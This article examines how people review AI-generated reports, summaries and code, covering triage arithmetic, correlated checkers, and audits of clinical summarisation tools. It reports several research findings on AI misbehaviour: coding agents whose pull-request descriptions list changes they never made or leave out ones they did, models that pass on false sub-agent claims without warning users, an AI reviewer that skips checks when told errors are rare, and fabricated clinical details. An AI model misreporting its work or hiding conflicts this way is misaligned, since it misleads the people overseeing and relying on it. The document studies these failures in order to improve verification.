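# Reviewing AI-generated text by hand or through a second model, and the cost of trusting the summary

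## What it means to filter and distil AI-generated text

Filtering AI-generated text means deciding which of it to read, accept or reject, and distilling it means shortening it. People did both to human writing long before language models, with the help of abstracts, editors and assistants. The spread of machine-written reports, clinical notes, code and research papers has made both everyday tasks. Many people now have a second model do part of the work by summarising a text, answering questions about it, criticising it or ranking it against others. The second model may be the same one that wrote the text. The text under review is whatever someone must finally accept, correct or reject.

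Suppose a manager receives a 40-page AI-written report that recommends a new supplier. On page 23, the yearly cost is given as $1.4 million, but the figure in the supplier's price list is $4.1 million. The report also describes the contract as cancellable on 30 days' notice but omits that the company cannot cancel in the first year. Whether the manager catches each flaw depends on how she checks the report.

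| How the manager checks | The wrong cost | The missing exception |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 40 pages | She sees the figure, and catches it if she knows roughly what the service costs or if another page contradicts it | No page marks the gap; she notices it only if she expects such contracts to have a minimum term |
| Skims headings and conclusions | She can catch it only if the figure recurs there | She probably passes over the cancellation terms altogether |
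| Checks 10 of about 200 claims against their sources | She has one chance in 20 of picking the figure | She has one chance in 20 of picking the cancellation sentence, and must then read far enough into the contract |
| Reads a second model's one-page summary | The summary repeats the wrong figure or drops it | The report lacks the exception, so a summary of the report lacks it too |
| Asks a second model questions | A question about costs may turn up a clash with another page | If she asks about exceptions, a model that has only the report correctly answers that the report lists none |
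| Asks a second model for a critique | The model may flag the figure if it clashes with the rest of the report | The model may suspect a minimum term from general knowledge of contracts, perhaps alongside suspicions that prove groundless |

Having the price list and the contract matters more here than the choice of method. Either the manager or the second model can find both flaws by checking the text against those documents. Without them, a reviewer can catch the flaw in the cost only through prior knowledge or an inconsistency, and the flaw involving the exception only through prior knowledge.

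### Why people no longer read everything

The manager faces this choice because text now takes little effort to produce but still takes effort to read. Drawing on a panel discussion with people from industry, Tate and Yang write in *'Like drinking from a firehose'* that someone who knows how to prompt a model can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting. A document's creator used to do about 80 percent of the work and its reviewer the other 20. Tate and Yang think these shares have now swapped, and that some reviewers cope by leaving problems uncorrected. These claims are based on practitioners' impressions rather than measurements.

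arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before peer review and volunteer moderators screen them, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. From October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three active at once. Gault (2026) reports that good papers had been waiting days or weeks because a small group of authors took up so much of the moderators' time. Despite the cap, submissions reached another record in October, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv staff name AI as one cause of the surge, though models did not write all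 of these papers and arXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool if they disclose it.

Checking a text can also cost more money than writing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of having a model write a piece of misinformation with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writing model, an article cost 1.38 US cents to write and 17.89 cents to check, about thirteen times as much. Web searches made up most of the checking cost. For the cheapest writing models, the ratio went above 100. These ratios do not transfer directly to office work, because a manager who already has the price list on her desk has a much easier job than an agent searching the open web.

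A writer produces a text once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to spend effort too, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues. Summaries are appealing largely for this reason, since one short version can serve fifty readers, but any mistake in it also reaches all fifty.

### Ways of checking, by hand and with a second model

In direct review, a person checks the text without a second model. The thorough way is to read all of it with the sources open. Skimming takes less time, as does a spot check, in which the reviewer traces a sample of claims to their sources. The reviewer can also run code or a calculation, which is not possible with prose. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a programming task they had done with AI. In 52.8 percent of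 the accounts the researcher ran the generated code, while about 3 percent mentioned automated tests and 2 percent a review by another person.

Spot checks become less useful as the text grows. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who picks five claims at random and passes the text if all five hold up. If two claims are false, a text with ten claims passes 22 percent of the time, and one with eighty passes 88 percent of the time. Bańka and Chudziak assume that the reviewer never misjudges a claim she checks, which overstates how well real reviewers do. They also count only claims in the text, so an exception the writer left out is never sampled.

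The most common shortcut with a second model is summary-first review, in which a person reads the model's summary before the text under review, or instead of it. Interrogation means asking a model questions about the text to find its weak points. A critique is the model's list of suspected errors, which the person then has to confirm or dismiss. A model can also score or rank many texts so that a person knows where to start. Triage means using a quick first look to decide which texts get a full reading, and that first look can be a skim, a summary or a ranking.

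Filtering and distilling are easy to distinguish in theory but tend to overlap in practice. A manager who reads ten summaries to choose which two reports to spend her afternoon on is using distilled text to filter. If a summary misleads her, she wastes an afternoon or overlooks a good report. If she instead approves a 40-page report based on its summary, she accepts 40 pages she has not read. The summary may be the same in both cases, but she relies on it for a much larger decision in the second.

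*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) offers a scale for declaring how much a text has been checked. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are acceptance without review, automated review only, human review of selected parts or aspects, human review of the whole, and structured validation, such as independent checks of the claims or review by several people. Summary-first review fits this scale badly. Someone who has read only the summary may sincerely report having reviewed the document, but the accurate label is automated review only, because no person has looked at the text itself.

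None of these methods removes the work of checking. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), drug-development professionals who use AI for literature searches described invented publications, wrong citations and inaccurate summaries. Their effort had moved from finding studies to verifying what the tools returned. One participant never relied on a single AI tool for fear that it would miss relevant studies, which checking the returned citations cannot rule out.

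### Summaries of human-made sources and summaries of AI-written text

The word "summary" covers two situations that discussions of AI review often run together.

In one case, a model summarises something people made, such as a recorded conversation, a court judgment or a research paper. The summary is the text under review, and a checker can compare it with the source and count the differences. AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, are an example. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited three commercial scribes and found that two of them recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. Nobody can examine a patient's abdomen by telephone, and the transcript contains no examination, so the error is indisputably the scribe's.

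In the other situation, a second model summarises text that a model wrote, as with the manager's report. Comparing the summary with the report now answers only half of her question. A summary can match the report in every detail and still repeat the report's mistaken $1.4 million. It can also leave the cost out, so that she never sees the error. The second model might even correct the figure without saying so, and she would then approve the report believing it contains the right number. A human-written source can be wrong too, and experts who judged summaries of medical literature for *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) remarked that a summary should not carry wrong information forward from its source. But the manager asked for the summary in order to find out whether the source is sound.

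Most of the research is on summaries of human-made sources, so its results apply to AI-written text only by inference. If a model drops qualifications when it summarises a judge's opinion, it probably also drops them when it summarises a machine-written report. The inference is weaker for errors that were already in the report, because an audit that treats the source as correct cannot count them.

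Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, asked 14 models, mostly small or mid-sized ones, to summarise three named documents. The models could not see the documents, but they could call on a sub-agent, a helper model, and received a five-sentence summary of each one, which the researchers had altered. For instance, the researchers changed the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer so that the design relied on convolution instead of attention. When a false claim replaced a true one, the models carried it into their final answer in 40.1 percent of cases on average. When the researchers added a false claim and left the true ones in place, the figure was 27.3 percent. Across the whole study, which also covered web search and code execution, models rarely warned the user of a conflict, even when they had questioned in their reasoning what they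 received. The remaining cases are not all successes, since a model that leaves out a false claim may have doubted it or may simply have run short of room.

When an AI coding agent proposes a change, it also writes a description that summarises its code for the human reviewer. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 such descriptions and flagged 1.7 percent as badly out of line with the code. That percentage is rough, because the scoring rule missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. They also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type. In 45.4 percent of them, the description listed changes the agent had not made, and in 22 percent it left out significant changes the agent had made.

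Summary-first review has reached published science. *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026), a study of materials that convert heat into electricity, used AI agents for much of the work and includes a table of what the researchers verified themselves. In one step, five Claude Opus agents traced a set of answers back to their origins. A GPT-6 Astra model then found that one value had not been converted, which the Claude agents had missed. The researchers state that for this step they read only the summary and did not check the trace reports or the source records. They add that agreement between two families of models does not guarantee correctness. Two checkers, or a writer and a checker, may have correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same items more often than they would by chance. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it would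 be if their errors were independent.

### Omissions, fabrications and how researchers count them

A fabrication is a statement in a summary or draft that the source does not support. The telephone examination and the $1.4 million are both fabrications, even if the slip that produced the second was innocent. An omission is something important in the source that the summary or draft leaves out. Medical students in a Yale study worked with AI-drafted notes that often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

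Much of the difficulty in counting omissions is deciding which details mattered, since every summary leaves things out on purpose. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the grades agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, two graders from different model families reached 0.66. Two audits can therefore report different omission rates for the same summaries if they use different rules for what a summary should keep.

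Omissions are also hard to see. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still lack a condition or quantity that changes the meaning of the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that the missing item leaves no text to inspect. A reader can look up a doubtful figure, but nothing in the plausible sentence "the company can cancel on 30 days' notice" shows that it is true only from the second year onward.

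Models have trouble spotting omissions even when they have the source. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and an edited copy and asked what was missing, and the models of that time did badly. One proposed cause is that a Transformer works by weighing the pieces of text it is given, and a deletion leaves no piece to weigh. Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes against transcripts. They think the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Detection improved, though only partly, when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. People may differ from models, since Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. The listing method needs the source, so a second model that has only the manager's report can list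 every fact in it and still not find the first-year exception.

Researchers score a reviewer or a checking model mainly by its catch rate, the share of the errors present that it finds. If a report has 20 errors and a reviewer finds 12, the catch rate is 60 percent. Because nobody knows how many errors an ordinary report has, many experiments use errors that the researchers planted. A catch rate means little without the number of false alarms, which are correct passages that the checker marks as wrong, because a checker that flagged every sentence would catch every error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) documents one kind of false alarm in detail, with 37 criticisms in which an AI reviewer wrongly marked information as missing from a scientific paper. The study attributes these to the reviewer's limited memory. When the material grew too long, the model summarised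 it for its own use, and the summary left out the information.

Overreliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A high acceptance rate does not prove overreliance, because people should accept correct output. To distinguish overreliance from justified acceptance, Yang and colleagues looked at items that a model had answered correctly on its own and counted how often a corrupted source changed its answer. The equivalent test for human reviewers compares their decisions on flawed drafts with their decisions on sound ones, or with the decisions they make without a draft.

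## The arithmetic of reading in full, reading a summary and checking twice

Each way of checking takes a certain number of hours and catches a certain share of the errors, so a manager can compare them on paper before she commits anyone's time. Suppose her company receives 200 AI-written reports, and 20 of them contain one serious error each. These numbers, like all the others about her reports, are invented only to show how the quantities depend on one another.

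### What a reader can catch from a summary

The manager catches an error from a summary only if the error is still visible there, which has probability v, and she then notices it, which has probability r. Her catch rate is the product of the two:

catch rate = v × r

In the supplier report, v for the wrong cost depends on whether the summary repeats the figure, and v for the missing exception is zero. When she reads the full report, v is 1 for every error in it, so her catch rate is r. The two kinds of reading may have different values of r. She may read a one-page summary more attentively than a forty-page report, but the summary lacks the passages that might have contradicted the wrong figure.

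Doctors do the same multiplication when one test decides whether a patient gets another. The share of cases that the pair detects is the first test's share multiplied by the second's, according to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for tropical diseases. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out that when a weak first test misses a patient, the patient never gets the second test, however good it is. Likewise, if only 30 percent of errors appear in the summaries, a reader who notices every one of them still catches only 30 percent of the total.

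### Two hundred reports

A full reading takes 30 minutes per report and catches 60 percent of the errors. The manager therefore spends 100 hours, catches 12 errors and misses 8.

Each summary takes 3 minutes to read, or 10 hours in all. With v = 0.3 and r = 0.6, the catch rate is 18 percent, so she catches an average of 3.6 errors per batch and misses 16.4. She catches 0.36 errors per hour, compared with 0.12 when reading in full, but only for ten hours, after which she has no summaries left to read.

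She could also spend the 3 minutes skimming the report. How much she would catch depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checking picks up the obvious errors and that deeper checking requires more laborious work, such as redoing a calculation. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If 30 minutes catch 60 percent of errors, κ is about 33 minutes. A 3-minute skim then catches about 9 percent, half as many as reading the summary would, while a full hour catches 84 percent. The formula assumes that she searches evenly, without knowing where to look. A manager who goes straight to the prices and cancellation terms should do better than 9 percent.

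Both totals grow in proportion to the number of reports. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that this holds for human checking in general: better AI lowers the effort per item, but twice the output still takes about twice the effort. Liang makes an exception for work that a machine can verify, such as code with tests or mathematics with proofs.

### When the saved hours are worth it

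By reading summaries, the manager saves 90 hours and misses 8.4 more errors. Dividing one by the other gives the break-even:

90 hours ÷ 8.4 errors ≈ 10.7 hours per error

She should read in full if a missed error would take more than 10.7 hours of work to fix later, and rely on the summaries if it would take less. The repair time has to include everyone's hours, since the person who fixes a bad contract is often not the person who approved it.

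Lijo calls this quantity the break-even defect cost and calculates it for each task. Here the manager saves 27 minutes per report and lets an extra error through in 4.2 percent of reports, so the break-even is again 27 ÷ 0.042, or about 640 minutes. Lijo also applies it to a published experiment with consultants, on a task the researchers chose because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 percent of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60 percent were right. The break-even is about 47 minutes, so using AI saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than that.

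Compared with checking nothing, reading the summaries takes the manager 10 hours and catches 3.6 errors, or 2.8 hours per error. She should therefore check nothing if a missed error wastes less than 2.8 hours, read summaries if it wastes between 2.8 and 10.7, and read in full above that. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the general rule that a more expensive check is worthwhile only if its extra cost is below the loss per error times the extra errors it catches. If a missed error wastes 9 hours, for example, she should read only the summaries, even though full reading takes an average of 8.3 hours per error caught, because each error beyond the 3.6 that summaries catch takes 10.7 hours to find.

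### Using summaries to choose what to read

In triage, the manager reads all 200 summaries and then picks 50 reports to read in full. Suppose those 50 contain 12 of the 20 errors. That is possible even though only 6 errors are visible in the summaries, because she can pick a report for its subject, the money at stake or an odd conclusion. Full reading catches 60 percent of the 12, or 7.2 errors. She spends 10 hours on the summaries and 25 on the reports.

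If she picked 50 reports at random, they would contain 5 errors on average, and she would catch 3. That comparison slightly favours triage because triage takes 10 hours longer. In the same 35 hours, she could read 70 random reports and catch 4.2 errors on average.

| What the manager reads (invented figures) | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 10 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
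| 50 random reports | 25 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| 70 random reports | 35 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| All summaries, then 50 chosen reports | 35 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| All reports | 100 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

Triage does slightly better still if she notes the errors she spots in the summaries. If all 3.6 of those are in the chosen reports and she finds 60 percent of the other 8.4, she finds about 8.6 errors in total.

The 70 random reports contain 7 errors, so the summaries are worth the 10 hours only if the 50 chosen reports contain more than 7. If they contain fewer, she should skip the summaries and read at random. Triage also limits how many errors she can find, because 8 are in reports she never opens, and reading the other 50 more carefully won't find them.

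Adding triage changes the earlier break-even. Going from summaries alone to triage takes 25 more hours and catches 3.6 more errors, or about 6.9 hours per error. Going from triage to reading everything takes another 65 hours and catches 4.8 more, or 13.5 hours per error. If a missed error wastes 12 hours, reading all 200 reports is worthwhile when summaries are the only alternative, but not when triage is available.

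A first look helps only if it shows which reports are more likely to contain errors. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which an easy check scores each answer and a more demanding one is available when needed. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, the best policy has two cut-offs: accept answers above the upper one, reject those below the lower one and send the rest to the more demanding check. The scores also have to be decisive, meaning often close to 0 or 1. A model that gave each of the manager's reports a 10 percent chance of containing an error would be exactly right on average but no help in choosing 50. For document work in financial firms, Ahuja (2026) estimated in *The Checking Problem* that people had to review all of a tool's output when it came without a confidence level, and 49 percent when it came with sources and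 a confidence level.

### Checking twice

If two checkers each miss 30 percent of the errors, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that both miss only 9 percent. That is correct only if their misses are independent. Let m be the share that each checker misses, and score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each checker's score then has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m). The correlation k is the amount by which their joint misses exceed m², divided by that variance. Rearranging gives

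share that both miss = m² + k·m(1 − m)

At k = 0 the second term vanishes. At k = 1 the result is m, because both checkers miss the same errors and the second adds nothing. With m = 0.3 and k = 0.6, the chance that both miss an error is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or about 22 percent. Out of 20 errors, one checker alone misses 6 on average, two independent checkers both miss 1.8, and two correlated ones both miss 4.3. The second checker therefore finds 70 percent of the errors the first one missed if the two are independent, but only 28 percent if they are correlated.

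A correlation of 0.6 is high but plausible, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured correlations between 0.16 and 0.60 among pairs of model judges, with an average of 0.39. At 0.39, both checkers miss the same 17 percent of errors.

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail separately. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts that the failures coincided because some inputs are hard for everyone. The same paper describes a satellite catalogue in which two supposedly independent checks imported the same table of constants, so they could never disagree about a satellite's status code, even when the table was wrong. Two models that review the manager's report without the supplier's price list can similarly miss the same error.

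Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains that each added checker helps less than the one before because the errors that get past the first checks are disproportionately the hard ones. In Han's model, with m = 0.3 and k = 0.6, a third checker lowers the share of errors that everyone misses from about 22 to 18 percent. If the checkers were independent, the share missed by all three would be under 3 percent. If there are some errors that no checker of a given kind can detect, adding more checkers of that kind can't reduce the missed share below the share of those errors. Han recommends changing the kind of checker, or the evidence it works from, rather than adding more of the same.

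The formula also gives the hours a second full reading of the manager's reports would take per extra error caught. Each reader misses 40 percent of the errors, and the second reading takes another 100 hours. If the two readers are independent, they catch 16.8 errors between them, 4.8 more than one reader, at about 21 hours per extra error. At k = 0.6 they catch 13.9, at about 52 hours per extra error. The second reading can therefore be reasonable or wasteful depending on k, which few offices have measured.

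She can estimate k from errors she already knows about. If each of two checkers misses 30 out of 100 and they miss 20 in common, k is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.52. According to Han, those errors should be ones that the writing model actually made. Planted errors may be easier to catch for a checker that resembles the writer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes this clear by comparing a checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws with its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If the first is higher, the checker shares the writer's blind spots. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Similarly, two colleagues who start from the same summary are not independent of each other.

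### What a clean sample proves

The manager might read a random sample, find no errors and conclude that the rest are fine. If a share p of all reports is flawed, the chance that n random ones are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, the left side is close to −n × p, so the bound is about 3/n.

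Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. If a reviewer checks 60 reports and finds no flaws, the rule puts the upper bound on the share of flawed reports at 5 percent, which still allows for 10 in 200.

The rule assumes that the reader never overlooks an error. If she catches only 60 percent, the bound after sixty apparently clean reports is 3 ÷ (0.6 × 60), or 8.3 percent. The rule also assumes that the reports are unrelated, but reports from one prompt or one data file tend to be right or wrong together. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a correction for animals from the same herd that also applies to these reports. It divides the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number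 of items in each group and ρ is the correlation within each group. With ρ = 0.2, sixty reports in groups of ten count as about 21 unrelated ones.

Lijo uses the 3/n rule to work out how much evidence someone needs before they stop checking. Suppose the manager loses 20 hours to each missed error. A half-hour reading that catches 60 percent of errors saves time only if more than 4.2 percent of reports are flawed. To show that the true share is lower, she needs about 72 clean reports with a reader who catches every error, or 120 with one who catches 60 percent. Reading 120 reports takes 60 hours, which is hardly worthwhile for a single batch of 200 but makes sense if similar reports from the same model will keep arriving.

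### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose that half of the 20 errors waste 2 hours each and the other half waste 18, an average of 10. At that average, the 8.4 extra misses waste 84 hours, less than the 90 hours that the summaries save. But summaries may preserve the minor errors better than the serious ones, for example if they keep the prices and drop the conditions. If v is 0.5 for the minor errors and 0.1 for the serious ones, she still catches 3.6 in total, but the extra misses are now 3 minor errors and 5.4 serious ones. These waste 103 hours, so full reading becomes the better choice.

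It also leaves out false alarms. If the summaries make her suspect 18 of the 180 sound reports, and each takes 20 minutes to clear up, she loses 6 hours. The saving falls to 84 hours and the break-even point to 10 hours per error, provided that full reading raises no false alarms. A false alarm can also introduce an error if she changes a figure that was right.

The assumption most likely to fail is that r stays fixed. Reviewers adjust their effort to how reliable they think a text is, and Lijo works out the consequences. Suppose a reviewer needs an average of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with it if it slips through. Checking saves time on average only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts are flawed. A reviewer who knows the share of flawed drafts spends about 12 minutes on each draft if that share is 10 percent and less than a minute if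 it is 1 percent. In both cases, errors remain in 0.85 percent of the finished texts. A better writing model therefore saves this reviewer time but doesn't reduce the errors in finished texts until fewer than about 0.85 percent of its drafts are flawed, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

A reviewer who believes the drafts are ten times more reliable than they are saves about 12 minutes of reviewing time per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are accounted for. A reviewer who underestimates their reliability by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

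Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could check a short brief by looking up nine figures in company filings. In one part of the test, 30 percent of the briefs contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3 percent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs. It corrected the error every time it looked at a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it didn't look. Telling the model to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The test involved a single model whose prompt stated the cost of each lookup and each missed error, so it isn't direct evidence about people. A reassuring summary could affect the manager as the false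 3 percent rate affected the model, and her full reading of the chosen reports would then catch fewer than 60 percent of their errors.

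## Audits of AI summaries: what they get wrong and leave out

The arithmetic so far covers errors already in the manager's report. A summary can also add errors or omit things the report got right. Researchers measure both with audits, in which people who know the subject check each summary against its source and count the fabrications and omissions. Much of this work is in medicine, where the source is a recorded consultation or a patient's record.

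### An audit of 100 emergency visits

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, randomly sampled 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They gave the doctor's note from each visit to GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and told each model to write a discharge summary without adding any information. The notes were typically about 800 words long, and GPT-4's summaries about 235. Two doctors training in emergency medicine then checked each summary section by section, from the patient's complaint to the plan for further care.

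The reviewers counted omissions, such as the concern that a patient had overdosed on Tylenol, and divided unsupported statements into inaccuracies and fabrications. An inaccuracy contradicts a correct value in the note, as when GPT-4 reported a negative examination result as positive. A fabrication, in their narrower sense, has no correct counterpart there, as when GPT-4 added follow-up with two specialist departments that the note never mentions.

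GPT-4 wrote 33 of its 100 summaries without any error, compared with 10 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Ten of GPT-4's summaries contained an inaccuracy, compared with 36 of GPT-3.5-turbo's. Fabrications appeared in 42 and 64 summaries respectively, and omissions in 47 and 50. GPT-4 misstated recorded facts much less often, but it left out something relevant almost as often. Its summaries were also about a third shorter.

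These figures depend on what the researchers chose to count. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes for privacy, and GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps with guesses, which account for 15 of its 48 fabrications. Many others were instructions for follow-up care or advice on when to return to hospital, which often suited the patient but were not in the note. Excluding both groups raises the share of error-free summaries from 33 to 47 percent. A hospital using its own complete notes would not have the gaps but would still get the invented instructions and advice, so the relevant figure for it is probably between the two.

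A senior physician also scored how much harm each of GPT-4's errors could do, from 0 for none to 7 for death. The average was 0.57. Only three of about 120 errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. In one, GPT-4 filled a gap with a diagnosis of "vertigo, probably caused by a stroke" when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions: one summary left out that the hospital had activated its emergency response for strokes, and another left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye. A hospital would want a careful reader to catch errors like these, and a low average is little help in judging how often they occur.

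### How the unit of counting changes the result

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a fabrication rate of 1.47 percent. Both this figure and the 42 percent figure come from tests of GPT-4, in versions from the same release. Most of the difference arises because the 1.47 percent is a share of sentences, while the 42 percent is a share of summaries.

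Researchers ran 18 experiments, each with notes on 25 consultations, and recruited 50 doctors to check the results. For each note, two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript of the consultation and marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 percent) were fabricated. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45 percent) were clinically relevant but missing from the notes.

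An average note had 29 sentences. If fabrications fell at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35 percent

Asgari and colleagues found 191 fabrications in 450 notes, an average of 0.42 per note, so at most 42 percent of the notes can contain one. The share is lower if the fabrications cluster in a few notes. Williams and colleagues found 0.58 errors per summary when inaccuracies are included. They should be included here because Asgari and colleagues count a contradicted fact as a fabrication. The two studies therefore found similar numbers of errors per document, although their headline figures differ almost thirtyfold.

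Omissions are harder to compare. The 3.45 percent omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, including remarks that no note would keep, so it doesn't show how many of the important details were lost. The rate works out to 3.8 omissions per note, about six times the number that Williams and colleagues found per summary. The two teams used different kinds of source and let reviewers judge what was relevant, so the gap may be due more to the audits than to GPT-4.

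The unit of comparison also affects which kind of error looks worse. Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that definition, 44 percent of fabrications and 17 percent of omissions were major, and they conclude that fabrications are more likely to cause harm. This is true of a single error picked at random, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major fabrications. If each error counts equally, a doctor who relies on such a note is more than three times as likely to be missing an important fact as to be reading an important falsehood.

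An average over 18 experiments also doesn't show how much the instructions mattered. GPT-4 made three fabrications in 25 notes in one experiment and 54 in another, where it first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from its list. Writing from the list also raised major omissions to 47, from 24 in an experiment without it, although Fox and colleagues found that a similar list helped models detect omissions in finished notes. A clinic therefore needs the error rate for its own set-up to know what to expect from a tool.

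### Tools that summarise a whole patient record

A patient record that has grown over several years is harder to summarize than a doctor's note or a short consultation. Hospitals now have tools that summarize these records, but they produce too many summaries for doctors to check sentence by sentence. Researchers instead use a second model that splits each summary into single claims and looks for support for each one in the record.

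Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets clinicians question a model that has access to the patient's record. They checked 719 summaries from the autumn of 2025 and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. Among errors from an earlier pilot, the researchers found events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values and actions attributed to the wrong person.

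Bodanki and colleagues (2026) evaluated a summarising tool built into the record system of a seven-hospital group. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the team's automated detector flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about 7 of the 60 facts in an average summary.

| Audit | Rate per sentence or fact | Average per summary | Share of summaries |
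|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of sentences | 0.42 | About 35% with at least one, if errors fall at random |
| Williams and colleagues | – | 0.58 | 42% with a fabrication, 10% with an inaccuracy |
| Shah and colleagues | – | 2.33 | 50% with two or more |
| Bodanki and colleagues, from Yesil Science | 11.79% of facts | About 7 | – |

The last two rows rely on automated judgements. Bodanki and colleagues compared their detector with physicians on 295 facts from five summaries and found 96.95 percent agreement, or about nine disagreements. The 3.05 percent disagreement rate is small for a detector, but large relative to the 11.79 percent of facts it flagged. If the same rate held throughout and every disagreement was a false alarm, about a quarter of the flagged facts would be correct. If the disagreements were all errors the detector missed, the true error rate would be closer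 to 15 percent.

Checking a summary claim by claim also cannot reveal what is missing from it. In the hospitals that Bodanki and colleagues studied, the tool drew on an average of only 5.8 percent of a patient's available notes. Many of the unused notes may have been routine or repetitive, so the summaries did not necessarily lose 94 percent of the important information. But a fact that appears only in an unused note cannot appear in the summary. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a similar tool at UC San Diego that ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The model could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, for the notes and the summary together. It therefore worked from a selection of notes, which left out some information before the model began writing.

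Bodanki and colleagues also had the tool write some summaries a second time. The two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs. An audit of one summary per patient can give a fair average for the tool, but two doctors who each request a summary of the same patient may get summaries that differ in meaning.

### Asking doctors whether they would sign

In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write discharge summaries from the notes of patients at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. Resident doctors then judged whether they would sign them. On nine cases that the team had held back for the final test, the doctors would have signed three summaries unchanged and five after minor changes, and they refused to sign one. With so few cases, the refusal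 rate in wider use could be anywhere from 2 to 43 percent. Only one doctor judged each summary, so the study could not measure how often doctors would disagree. It was published in July 2026 but used a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

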